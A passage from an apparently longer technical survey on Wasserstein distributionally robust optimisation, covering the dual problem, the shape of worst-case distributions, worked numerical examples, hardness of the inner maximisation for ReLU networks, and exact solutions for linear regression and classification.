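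Increasing λ penalises long moves more heavily, which brings the maximisers closer to the data. If each data point has a single maximiser, the derivative of the dual objective with respect to λ is ε^u minus the average u-th power of the distance moved. This derivative is zero at the optimal λ, so the average equals ε^u, the largest value the Wasserstein constraint allows.

In the earlier example, two equally likely points have losses that rise by 1 and by 3 per unit moved. At u = 2, a point with slope g moves the distance t that maximises gt − λt², which is g/(2λ), so the two points move 1/(2λ) and 3/(2λ). With ε = 1, the average squared distance, 10/(8λ²), must equal 1. This gives λ* = 1.12 and distances of 0.45 and 1.34, the same as before.

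*Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) finds the same form in planning problems where some decisions are made after the uncertainty is resolved. At u = 2, if the penalised problem at a data point has a unique solution, all the mass there shifts by the vector π/(2λ*), where π corresponds to the slope. A smaller λ* again means a longer shift.

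At u = 1, the penalised loss for the same two points becomes gt − λt. If λ is below 3, moving the second point further increases its penalised loss without limit, and if λ is above 3, neither point moves. At λ* = 3, the second point's penalised loss is the same at every distance, so the budget, rather than λ*, determines how far it moves. The first point stays where it is and the second moves two units.

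Gao and Kleywegt handle such ties in general. For each data point, they take the nearest and furthest maximisers of the penalised loss. Moving every point to its nearest maximiser gives an average transport cost of at most ε^u, while moving every point to its furthest gives at least ε^u. Some mixture of the two therefore has an average cost of exactly ε^u. So whenever a worst-case distribution exists and λ* is positive, at least one is a mixture of two displaced copies of the original distribution, with the same proportions at every data point.

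### Why at most one training point splits

For an empirical distribution on n points, this mixture can have 2n atoms (points with positive weight). Gao and Kleywegt reduce the number to n + 1 with a short linear programming argument.

Once the two candidate destinations of each of the n training points z_i are fixed, the attacker chooses only the share s_i, between 0 and 1, of each point's mass that goes to the further destination. The expected loss and the transport cost are both linear in these shares, and the transport cost must not exceed the budget. This linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of permitted choices, where at least n constraints hold with equality. Only one of these can be the budget constraint, so at least n − 1 of the shares are 0 or 1, and at most one training point has its mass split between its two destinations.

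Whenever a worst case exists, there is thus one of the form

$$P^{*}=\frac1n\sum_{i\ne i_0}\delta_{z_i^{*}}+\frac{s}{n}\,\delta_{\overline z}+\frac{1-s}{n}\,\delta_{\underline z}$$

where δ_z denotes a unit of mass at z. All the training points except number i₀ move whole to new positions z_i*, though some of these may be the old ones. The remaining point may split between two positions, each of which maximises its penalised loss. To say that a share s of an image moves is to say that the attacker alters that image with probability s each time it comes up.

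Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, derive the bound of n + 1 atoms without using the dual. They set up an infinite linear program whose unknowns are the masses sent from each training point to each possible destination. Its constraints are n equations, which fix the mass leaving each training point, and one budget constraint, so a corner solution has at most n + 1 positive entries. The n equations already imply that the total mass is 1, and including that as a separate equation would weaken the bound to n + 2. According to Yue and colleagues, Wozabal first showed that n + 3 atoms suffice, Owhadi and Scovel lowered this to n + 2, and Gao and Kleywegt then lowered it to n + 1.

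In general, the number of support points cannot be reduced further. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) shows this with a single data point at 0 and u = 1. Let the loss be max(0, z − 1) and suppose no data point can lie beyond 2. With ε = 1, moving all the mass by 1 leaves the loss at zero, whereas moving half of it to 2 gives an expected loss of ½. If the loss is concave, splitting never helps, because moving the whole point to the average of the two positions uses no more of the transport budget and does not lower the expected loss. Classifier losses, however, are rarely concave in the input.

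### Four points worked in full

Suppose a classifier correctly labels four training points, which lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from its decision boundary. The 0-1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. The Wasserstein ball has radius ε = 0.1.

To maximise the penalised loss at a point at distance r from the boundary, the attacker either leaves the point in place, which gives 0, or moves it to the nearest boundary point, which gives 1 − λr^u. Moving it only part of the way adds a penalty without raising the loss, and moving it past the boundary increases the penalty for the same loss. Hence φ_λ = max(0, 1 − λr^u), and a point moves if r^u is less than 1/λ. The attacker therefore moves points in order of their distance from the boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out.

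At u = 1 the average move may be at most 0.1, so the four points may move 0.4 in total. The nearest two must move 0.1 and 0.2 to be misclassified, which uses 0.3. The third must move 0.3, but only 0.1 is left, which is enough to move a third of its mass. The worst-case error is therefore (1 + 1 + ⅓)/4 = 0.583.

At u = 2, the average squared move can be at most 0.01, so the squared moves of the four points can total at most 0.04. Moving the first point uses 0.01. Moving all of the second would take 0.04, but only 0.03 remains, so three quarters of its mass can move. The error is (1 + ¾)/4 = 0.4375.

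At u = ∞ no point may move further than 0.1, so only the first reaches the boundary and the error is 0.25.

| Point | Share moved, u = 1 | Share moved, u = 2 | Share moved, u = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 from the boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 from the boundary | 1 | ¾ | 0 |
| 0.3 from the boundary | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 from the boundary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case error | 0.583 | 0.4375 | 0.25 |

For both finite exponents exactly one point splits, and the worst case has five atoms, one more than the sample.

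Taking the nearest points first is plausible, but plausibility does not exclude a cleverer plan. The dual does. For u = 1 the price should leave the split point indifferent between staying and moving, so 1 − 0.3λ = 0 and λ = 1/0.3. The cost term is λε = 0.333. The values of φ_λ at the four points are ⅔, ⅓, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The total is 0.583, which no plan can exceed and which the plan above attains. Other prices give weaker bounds:

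| λ | λε | Average of φ_λ | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 1/0.3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For u = 2, the net gain from moving the second point must be zero, so 1 − 0.04λ = 0 and λ = 25. The cost term is 25 · 0.01 = 0.25. Only the first point has a positive φ_λ, equal to 1 − 25 · 0.01 = 0.75, so the average over the four points is 0.1875. The total is 0.4375, as it should be.

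λ* also measures how sensitive the worst-case error is to the radius. At u = 1, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the worst-case error by 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. The slope is 10 while the attacker moves the first point, then 5, 1/0.3 and 2.5 for the next three. At ε = 0.25 all four points are on the boundary, and from there on λ* is zero and the attacker has unused budget. At ε = 0.075 the budget covers exactly the first two points, so no point is split and every value of λ from 1/0.3 to 5 is optimal.

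At u = ∞, the error jumps from 0 to 0.25 when the radius reaches 0.1, and to 0.5 when it reaches 0.2. A function with these jumps is not concave, so the argument with straight lines fails, which is why the dual with λ applies only to finite exponents. Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for u = ∞ separately and point out that, in this case, it matters whether the ball includes distributions at a distance of exactly ε. In this example, excluding them would lower the error from 0.25 to 0 at u = ∞ but would not change the supremum at u = 1 or u = 2.

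Gao and Kleywegt describe the same order of attack for any problem whose loss is the probability of leaving a given region. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) applies the dual at u = 2 to a continuous version, in which a linear classifier separates two Gaussian classes. The attacker moves every correctly classified point within λ^(−1/2) of the boundary and no others. Because no single point carries any mass, the attacker never has to split a point's mass.

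Suppose the distance to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified points, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. An attack of radius 0.1 raises the error from 2.3% to 2.9% for u = ∞, 8.4% for u = 2 and 17.4% for u = 1. The attacker reaches points up to 0.62 from the boundary when u = 2 and up to 1.06 when u = 1.

### When a worst-case distribution exists

The dual always gives the value of the inner problem at a positive radius, but the ball may contain no distribution that attains it. One cause is a loss that takes the lower value at a jump. Suppose that in the four-point example a point on the boundary still counts as correct. The attacker must then push points slightly past the boundary, which takes slightly more transport. They can bring the error as close to 0.583 as they like by shrinking the overshoot, but they can't reach it. Assuming that the loss is upper semicontinuous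 removes this problem.

The other cause is mass that escapes to infinity. Yue and colleagues give a condition that excludes it and is easy to check. Suppose that P has a finite u-th moment, as every empirical distribution does, that the loss is upper semicontinuous, and that for some exponent v smaller than u and some constant c

$$\ell(z)\le c\,\big(1+\|z-z_0\|^{v}\big)\quad\text{for all }z$$

Under these conditions, a worst-case distribution exists. For finite-dimensional data, any sequence of distributions in the ball whose expected losses approach the supremum has a subsequence that converges to a member of the ball. The limit's expected loss can fall short of the supremum only if part of the expected loss along the subsequence comes from ever smaller amounts of mass at ever greater distances. The budget limits the average of distance^u, so the expected loss from beyond a distance R is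 at most a constant times 1/R^(u−v). This bound goes to zero as R grows, so the limit attains the supremum.

By this test, the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network always has a worst-case distribution at u = 2, because the loss grows at most linearly. The test is inconclusive at u = 1. If the possible data points form a closed and bounded set, as images do, upper semicontinuity of the loss guarantees that a worst-case distribution exists for every u.

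The test is sufficient but not necessary. The loss x² with all data at 0 grows exactly as fast as the transport cost at u = 2, and moving 1% of the mass by 1 still attains the worst value at radius 0.1. Gao and Kleywegt give an exact criterion for upper semicontinuous losses on unbounded real vectors. It depends on how the optimal price compares with the growth rate κ:

- If some optimal λ* is greater than κ, a worst case exists.
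- If the only optimal price is λ* = κ > 0, a worst case exists when almost every data point has a maximiser of the penalised loss and the budget lies between the average cost of going to the nearest maximisers and that of going to the furthest.
- If the only optimal price is zero, a worst case exists when the loss has a highest value and the budget suffices to bring all the mass to the nearest points that have it.

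In every other case, no worst-case distribution exists. This criterion is harder to use than Yue and colleagues' because it requires solving the dual first.

### A problem without a worst case

The second condition can fail for a simple loss. Suppose all the data are at 0, u = 1, data points can take any non-negative value, and the loss is max(0, z − a) for some a > 0. The loss is zero up to a and then rises with slope 1, so κ = 1.

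The penalised loss max(0, z − a) − λz grows without limit if λ < 1, and has a maximum of 0, at z = 0, if λ ≥ 1. The dual therefore minimises λε over λ ≥ 1, which gives λ* = 1 and a worst-case expected loss of ε.

To get close to this value, the attacker sends a small share s of the mass a distance ε/s, which uses up the budget. Once ε/s exceeds a, the expected loss is

$$s\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{s}-a\Big)=\varepsilon-sa$$

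With a = 1 and ε = 0.1, moving 1% of the mass by 10 gives an expected loss of 0.09, moving 0.1% by 100 gives 0.099, and moving 0.01% by 1,000 gives 0.0999. These values approach 0.1, but no distribution attains it. The loss is strictly less than z for every z > 0, so if any mass moves, the expected loss is strictly less than the average distance moved, which is at most ε. If nothing moves, the expected loss is zero. By Gao and Kleywegt's criterion, no worst-case distribution exists because the only maximiser at λ* = 1 is the starting point, and leaving all the mass there uses none of the positive budget ε.

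Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the same example with a = 1. The earlier example, in which a single point had to split, also used this loss but did not allow data beyond 2. If the data cannot exceed some limit B > a, a worst case exists. For ε < B, it moves a share ε/B of the mass to B, which gives an expected loss of ε(1 − a/B). As B grows, this loss approaches ε while the share that moves approaches zero.

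The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero for points that a linear classifier gets right by a sufficient margin and rises linearly for the others. If all the training points exceed that margin and inputs are unbounded, the inner problem at u = 1 has no worst-case distribution. One exists if even a single training point lies on the sloping part, because the attacker can then use the entire budget to move that point.

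The dual gives the exact value of the inner problem even when no distribution in the ball attains it. For losses that are maxima of concave functions, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also provide a convex program for constructing distributions that approach this value. Its near-optimal solutions yield distributions in the ball whose expected losses converge to the value.

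## Why putting the sample in place of the true distribution leaves a hard problem

Since the true distribution P is unknown, a training program has to centre the ball on the empirical distribution instead. Deng and colleagues warn about this step because the worst-case distribution is so hard to find that regular optimisation methods do not easily reach the best parameters. This difficulty has several causes, some much easier to deal with than others.

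### Too many destinations

The sample distribution at the centre of the ball is supported on only n training points, but the Wasserstein ball around it also contains distributions that put probability on other inputs. The attacker must therefore consider moving probability from each training point to every possible input. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, the attacker could only reweight the training points, which is a convex problem with n unknowns.

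Rounding the inputs to a grid turns the inner problem into an ordinary linear program, with one unknown for each pair of training point and destination. Linear programs are easy to solve relative to their size, but the one for CIFAR-10 is too large for any computer to store. Each image holds 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10^7398 possible destinations.

If a worst case exists, some worst case has at most n + 1 atoms, which makes the problem far smaller. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the attacker needs to place at most 50,001 images, which means choosing about 154 million numbers. Computers routinely optimise that many. The problem is still hard because the expected loss, though linear in the masses, is as irregular a function of the positions as the network is of its input.

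### One global maximisation for each training point

When the sample replaces the true distribution, the expectation in the dual problem becomes an average of n penalised maxima, one for each training point. The search over λ is easy because the objective is a convex function of one number. Thirty steps of bisection narrow the interval by a factor of about a billion. But each step requires n maximisations over inputs, and every change to θ requires a new search over λ.

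These maximisations must also be global. A search that stops at a lower local maximum understates the penalised loss at that training point, so the total may no longer be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

If the penalised loss is concave in the input, every local maximum is global and simple gradient ascent finds it. Neural network losses are usually not concave in the input, and subtracting the transport penalty does not always make them concave. Convexity does not help, because it makes a function easy to minimise and the attacker is trying to maximise the loss.

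### A single ReLU is enough

A network with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from input to output can already mislead a local search. Suppose the only training point is at 0, u = 2, ε = 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(x)=0.2x+0.8\max(0,\,x-1.5)$$

The loss rises with slope 0.2 up to x = 1.5 and with slope 1 after that. For λ between about 0.07 and 0.33, the penalised loss ℓ(x) − λx² has two local maxima. One is on the gentle slope at x = 0.1/λ, with value 0.01/λ. The other is on the steep slope at x = 0.5/λ, with value 0.25/λ − 1.2.

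At λ = 0.2 both maxima equal 0.05. The far maximum is higher when λ is below 0.2, and the near one is higher when λ is above it. The dual objective is lowest at λ = 0.2, where it equals 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25.

The worst-case distribution splits the mass between the two maximisers, with an eighth at 2.5 and the rest at 0.5. The average squared distance is then exactly 1, and the expected loss is ⅛·1.3 + ⅞·0.1 = 0.25.

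Now suppose the attacker looks for the maximum by gradient ascent in small steps from the training point. The ascent climbs the gentle slope and stops at 0.1/λ without reaching the steep part. The dual objective computed this way is λ + 0.01/λ, which has a minimum of 0.20 at λ = 0.1.

| λ | Near maximum | Far maximum | Bound from local ascent | True bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
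| 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The mistake is not visible in the output. At λ = 0.1 the ascent stops at x = 1, which uses exactly the permitted budget, as a correct solution would. The distribution with all its mass at 1 is in the ball and has a loss of 0.20, so 0.20 is a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss. It is not a valid upper bound, because an attacker can achieve 0.25.

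Starting the ascent from several places would solve this example, since any start far enough beyond 1.5 leads to the far maximum. With 3,072 coordinates instead of one, no practical number of starting points covers the space.

### What the hardness theorems prove

Finding the global maximum is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

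Sinha and colleagues consider changes to a single input where each coordinate may vary within its own limits, as under an l_∞ constraint. They prove that for some parameters of a ReLU network, finding the change that raises the loss most is NP-hard. Their proof uses a construction by Katz and colleagues that translates logical formulas into networks, so that a formula can be true exactly when some permitted input raises the loss to a given level. Finding the maximum loss and comparing it with that level would therefore decide whether the formula can be true.

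Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that one hidden layer is enough, and that even a rough approximation is hard. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours, and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. This is a known NP-hard problem. They translate it into a network with k inputs:

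1. Each node receives a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
2. For each input, the network adds a narrow bump of height 1 at the number of every node of one colour. The input thus earns a full point only if it names a node of that colour.
3. For each pair of inputs, the network adds a narrow ridge of height 1 wherever their sum matches two nodes that the graph joins.

If the k nodes exist, the highest output is k + k(k − 1)/2, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. For three colours, the highest output is either 6 or at most 5. Subtracting 5 from every output makes the highest output 1 in the first case and at most 0 in the second. An algorithm that approximated the highest output within any factor, however large, could distinguish the two cases, so such an approximation is also NP-hard.

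The time needed to find a ReLU network's maximum depends heavily on the number of inputs. The network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, so one can find the maximum by solving a linear program on every region. With h hidden layers of width w and m inputs, this takes about w^(hm) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units has at most about 500,000 regions with two inputs, but up to 2.7 × 10^23 with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to m. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical problems take exponential time.

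Deep networks can be hard even with few inputs, however. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove hardness for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. The input's base-4 digits encode the truth values of a formula's variables, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Two variables give the valid codes 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16, and twenty give more than a million. The early layers check that the input is close to a valid code, and the later layers check the formula. If some assignment makes the formula true, the output is zero at that assignment's code. Otherwise, the output is at least ½ everywhere. Deciding whether the output reaches zero is therefore NP-complete. Confirming that it never falls below ½, or equivalently confirming an upper bound on the negated network, is coNP-complete. Networks with one neuron per layer are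 easy, and the complexity for two or three neurons per layer remains open.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest change to an input, measured in the l_1 norm, that makes a network misclassify it. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln N of the size of this change for every network with N neurons. With 10,000 neurons, ln N is 9.2.

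The difficulty extends beyond ReLU networks. Deng and colleagues note that robust optimisation is NP-hard even for quadratic models if the set of permitted changes is a polyhedron. For example, the loss could be the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over all edges of a graph, where each node i has a coordinate x_i between −1 and 1. This loss is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every coordinate is −1 or 1. An edge then contributes 4 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Maximising the loss therefore means splitting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

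### From single inputs to the Wasserstein ball

These theorems concern changes to a single input within fixed limits, whereas the Wasserstein attacker has a budget shared across inputs. At u = ∞ there is no shared budget, so the hardness results apply directly.

The hardness also holds for finite u in one simple case. If there is a single training point, all inputs are confined to a box, and the radius is at least the largest distance between points in the box, then every distribution on the box lies in the ball. The worst expected loss is then the highest loss anywhere in the box, and the theorems on ReLU networks and quadratic losses show that finding this maximum is hard.

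This argument does not cover small radii, where the penalty can make a hard problem easy. If the loss is again quadratic, but now with unbounded inputs, u = 2 and l_2 distances, the penalised loss is also quadratic. It is concave if λ is at least the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines the loss, and grows without limit if λ is smaller. Either way, it has no local maximum that is not also a global maximum.

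The theorems also do not show that trained networks are hard to attack. They concern the worst case in a family of networks, and a network built from a graph or a formula may be much harder to attack than one trained on photographs. Some results about a network's output also do not apply to its loss. In a two-class model, the cross-entropy falls as the output for the correct class minus the output for the other class rises, so the input that minimises this difference also maximises the loss. An exact solution to one problem therefore solves the other, but a result about approximation factors for one does not carry over to the other.

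A cruder bound avoids the n maximisations. If the loss never changes by more than K per unit of movement, the worst-case loss exceeds the average training loss by at most Kε, whatever the exponent u. In the one-ReLU example, K = 1, so the bound is 1, four times the true value of 0.25.

The smallest valid K for a neural network is the Lipschitz constant of its output, which is hard to compute. Froese and colleagues show that computing it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer under every l_p norm, and that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two. Multiplying suitable norms of the successive weight matrices gives a valid K quickly, but usually a loose one. Froese and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for computing the Lipschitz constant in the l_1 norm for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input.

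### Why minibatches need a common price

Training on a large data set uses minibatches, which are small random groups of training points. Minibatches cause no trouble in standard adversarial training, but a shared budget is hard to divide among them.

In the earlier example, four points lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from a decision boundary, and the worst-case error is 0.583 when u = 1 and ε = 0.1. Now suppose training splits the points into two minibatches of two, each with its own ball of radius 0.1. If the two nearest points are paired, the worst-case error is 0.75 for that pair and 0.33 for the other, an average of 0.54. The average over all three ways of forming pairs is 0.5625. If every point is its own minibatch, the average is 0.52.

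Splitting the data this way never overstates the worst case, because the separate attacks together form one attack on the whole sample that stays within the overall budget. It can understate the worst case, because some of the budget may go to points far from the boundary when it would have more effect on nearer ones. The objective therefore depends on the minibatch size, which plays no part in the original problem.

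Using the same multiplier λ for every sample point avoids this, because a random minibatch then gives an unbiased estimate of the average penalised maximum over the sample. The program can also update λ during training. After each minibatch, it averages the distances the points moved, each raised to the power u, then raises λ if this average exceeds ε^u and lowers λ if it is below ε^u. This amounts to minimising the dual objective over θ and λ together.

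The shared budget is thus manageable if the maximisations are exact. With local ascent, however, the same rule gives the wrong value of λ. In the one-ReLU example, it would lower λ to 0.1 instead of 0.2, because the moves that the ascent finds use the full budget only at 0.1.

The penalised method for neural networks keeps λ constant, which is simpler, but the radius then depends on θ. Suppose training halves both weights in the one-ReLU example, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.1 and 0.4, while λ stays at 0.2. The far maximum disappears and the attacker moves the whole point by only 0.25, so training now uses a ball of radius 0.25 instead of the intended 1.

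### Gradients for the outer problem

Training θ requires the gradient of the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues prove a simple rule for this gradient when the penalised loss is smooth and strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has exactly one maximiser, which moves gradually as θ changes. The gradient of the maximum with respect to θ is the gradient of the loss at that maximiser, calculated with the maximiser held fixed.

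If there are several maximisers, in general only directional derivatives exist. Let b be the weight of the ReLU unit in the example, currently 0.8, and keep λ at 0.2, where 0.5 and 2.5 tie. If b increases, the attacker chooses 2.5, and the maximum rises with slope 1. If b decreases, the attacker chooses 0.5, where the ReLU is inactive, and the maximum does not change.

The worst-case loss over the ball still has a derivative at this point, because the budget determines how the mass splits. An eighth of the mass is at 2.5, so the derivative with respect to b is ⅛. A program that uses local ascent puts all the mass at 1 and computes a derivative of zero. It therefore leaves b unchanged, although lowering b would reduce the worst-case loss.

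When several distributions within the budget are equally bad, the worst-case loss can have a kink. Take two equally likely training points whose losses rise by θ and 4 − θ per unit of movement, for θ between 0 and 4, and suppose θ does not affect the loss at the original positions. With u = 1 and ε = 1, the attacker uses the whole budget on the steeper point, so the average loss rises by the larger of θ and 4 − θ. This increase is smallest at θ = 2, where the two slopes are equal. The gradient is −1 just below this value and +1 just above it, so gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping across it. Such ties are common at the solution, because reducing the larger of two quantities often raises the other until they are equal.

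There may also be no worst-case distribution at which to evaluate a gradient. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives a condition under which none exists, which covers many convex losses when u = 1 and inputs are unbounded. The condition is that the steepness of the loss has a finite supremum and is below it at every training point. Logistic regression with a non-zero θ satisfies this for every data set, since the steepness of its loss approaches the supremum but never reaches it.

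### The best parameters may not be unique

Deng and colleagues also point out that the robust parameters may not be well defined, since several values of θ may be equally good. This can happen even when ordinary training has a single solution. Suppose a model predicts xθ, the loss is the absolute error, and the only training point is x = 1, y = 1, with a fixed label. Ordinary training gives θ = 1. For every exponent u, the worst-case loss is

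$$|\theta-1|+\varepsilon|\theta|$$

The best choice is still θ = 1 when ε is below 1, and θ = 0 when ε is above 1. At ε = 1, every θ from 0 to 1 gives a worst-case loss of 1, so these models are equally good by the robust criterion even though they make different predictions.

Some forms of non-uniqueness are harmless. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their weights, changes θ but leaves every prediction the same.

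A jump like the one at ε = 1 makes it hard to follow the best parameters as the radius grows, which is what Deng and colleagues want to do. They instead define their influence function for an approximation in which each training point moves, with all its mass, to one new location. The best parameters for this approximation need not be unique either, but they show that, under their smoothness and convexity conditions, the initial rate at which these parameters change as ε increases from zero is unique.

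### Smooth losses and small radii

The inner problem becomes easy when the loss is smooth and λ is large. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of movement in the l_2 norm. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty λ‖x′ − x‖₂² curves upwards by 2λ in every direction. Once λ is at least L/2, subtracting the penalty from the loss gives a concave function, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

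However, a large λ keeps the attacked inputs close to the data, so the guarantee covers only small radii. A ReLU has a sharp corner, so the one-ReLU loss has no finite L. Replacing max(0, t) with the smooth function 0.1·log(1 + e^(10t)) gives L = 2 and makes the penalised loss concave for λ ≥ 1. At λ = 1 the attacker moves the training point by about 0.1, a tenth of the radius in the original problem. A smoother replacement would extend the guarantee to larger radii but change the model more.

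Sinha and colleagues tested the condition on MNIST, using a network with exponential linear units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. With λ at about 0.37, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved λ to train against larger changes, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. They regard their method as a heuristic in that range, like other forms of adversarial training.

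The argument also depends on the exponent and the norm. At u = 1 the penalty grows linearly away from the data point, so it adds no curvature in that direction. A similar problem arises with the squared l_∞ norm, which depends only on the largest coordinate, so the penalty cannot offset a loss that curves upwards in any other coordinate.

Structure other than smoothness can also help. The one-ReLU loss is the larger of two linear functions, 0.2x and x − 1.2. Each is concave after subtracting λx², so an attacker can maximise the two separately and keep the better result, which gives the correct value for every λ > 0. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* uses the same idea for its results at u = 1, with concave functions in place of linear ones. In principle, one can write the output of every ReLU network as a maximum of concave functions, but this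 takes at least one function for each separate peak. The layers that Bournez and colleagues use to recognise valid codes for twenty variables already produce about a million peaks.

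## Models for which the sample problem can be solved exactly

In a linear model, the prediction x·θ changes at the same rate everywhere, so the attacker knows the most damaging direction in advance and only has to decide how far to move each training point. With a neural network, the attacker has to search for the inputs with the highest loss. For linear models with several standard losses, the remaining problem is convex and sometimes has a closed-form solution.

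### Linear regression with squared loss

Let r_i = x_i·θ − y_i be the residual at training point i, and suppose only inputs can move. Moving x_i a distance t_i in the worst direction raises the loss there to (|r_i| + t_i‖θ‖_q)², so the attacker chooses n distances instead of n vectors. Stefansson and colleagues prove that for every u from 2 to ∞ the worst expected loss over the whole Wasserstein ball is

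$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge 0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^{\,u}\Big)^{1/u}\le\varepsilon$$

Each training point moves whole here, although the ball also contains distributions that split points. Splitting does not help because of how the loss depends on the transport cost. If the attacker spends a cost ν = t^u on a point, the loss there is

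$$r^2+2|r|\,\|\theta\|_q\,\nu^{1/u}+\|\theta\|_q^2\,\nu^{2/u}$$

For u ≥ 2 this is concave in ν, so splitting a point and moving the parts at different transport costs raises the loss no more than moving the whole point at the average cost. For u < 2, the worst case is infinite unless θ = 0. Other researchers had already found the exact worst case at u = 2 and u = ∞, and shown that the program gives a lower bound for the exponents in between.

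At u = 2 the maximum has a closed form. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_q\big)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\|\theta\|_q\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i t_i^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training points. Both inequalities become equalities when the attacker spends the whole budget and moves each point in proportion to the size of its residual. The worst-case loss is therefore (√MSE + ε‖θ‖_q)².

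Suppose that two training points have residuals 1 and 3, so the mean squared error is 5, and that ‖θ‖_q = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Exponent | Distances moved | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u = 2 | 0.22 and 0.67 | 7.486 |
| u = 4 | 0.41 and 0.56 | 7.323 |
| u = ∞ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.25 |

The last row is standard adversarial training. With a shared budget, the attacker concentrates on the points that the model already fits badly.

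### From the square-root Lasso to adversarial training

Minimising (√MSE + ε‖θ‖_q)² over θ is the same as minimising √MSE + ε‖θ‖_q. If distance between inputs is measured in the l_∞ norm, the penalty is the l_1 norm of θ, and the problem is the square-root Lasso. Statisticians use this method to select a few relevant inputs, because an l_1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The square-root Lasso (u = 2) and adversarially trained regression (u = ∞) are the two ends of one family, and Stefansson and colleagues show that several properties known at the ends also hold for every u in between.

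One of these concerns large radii. The best θ is zero, so the model ignores its inputs, exactly when

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\big\|\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i\big\|_p}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|^{u^*}\big)^{1/u^*}}$$

where 1/u + 1/u* = 1. For two points with x = 1 and outcomes 1 and 3, this happens at ε = 0.894 when u = 2 and at ε = 1 when u = ∞.

When inputs have more coordinates than there are training points, many choices of θ usually fit the data perfectly. Below a certain positive radius, robust training selects a perfect fit with the smallest l_q norm, so the training error stays at zero. This threshold is the same for every u above 2 and at least as high at u = 2. For example, if two training inputs have l_2 length 1 and are at right angles, with outcomes 1 and 3, the perfect fit is optimal up to ε = 0.71 for u = 2 but only up to 0.53 for u > 2.

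The statistical accuracy of the family hardly depends on u. Suppose the data follow a linear rule plus Gaussian noise, and the inputs are bounded. With a radius proportional to √(log d / n), where d is the number of coordinates, the average squared gap between the fitted and the true predictions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and as fast as 1/n under the l_∞ norm if the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The radius does not depend on the noise level, which is usually unknown. Stefansson and colleagues observed both rates in simulations with u = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. Their theorems give only upper bounds on the error, so the choice of u could still matter on particular data sets.

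### Linear classification with hinge or logistic loss

Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let m_i = y_i(x_i·θ) be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Neither loss rises by more than the margin falls, and moving an input a distance t lowers its margin by at most t‖θ‖_q. When u = 1, inputs move an average distance of at most ε, so the average loss can rise by at most ε‖θ‖_q.

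With fixed labels and unbounded inputs, an attacker can come as close to this limit as they like. Both losses are convex in the margin, and far on the wrong side of the boundary their slope is 1 or close to it. A small share of the mass sent a long way therefore gains nearly ‖θ‖_q per unit of transport. The worst-case loss is

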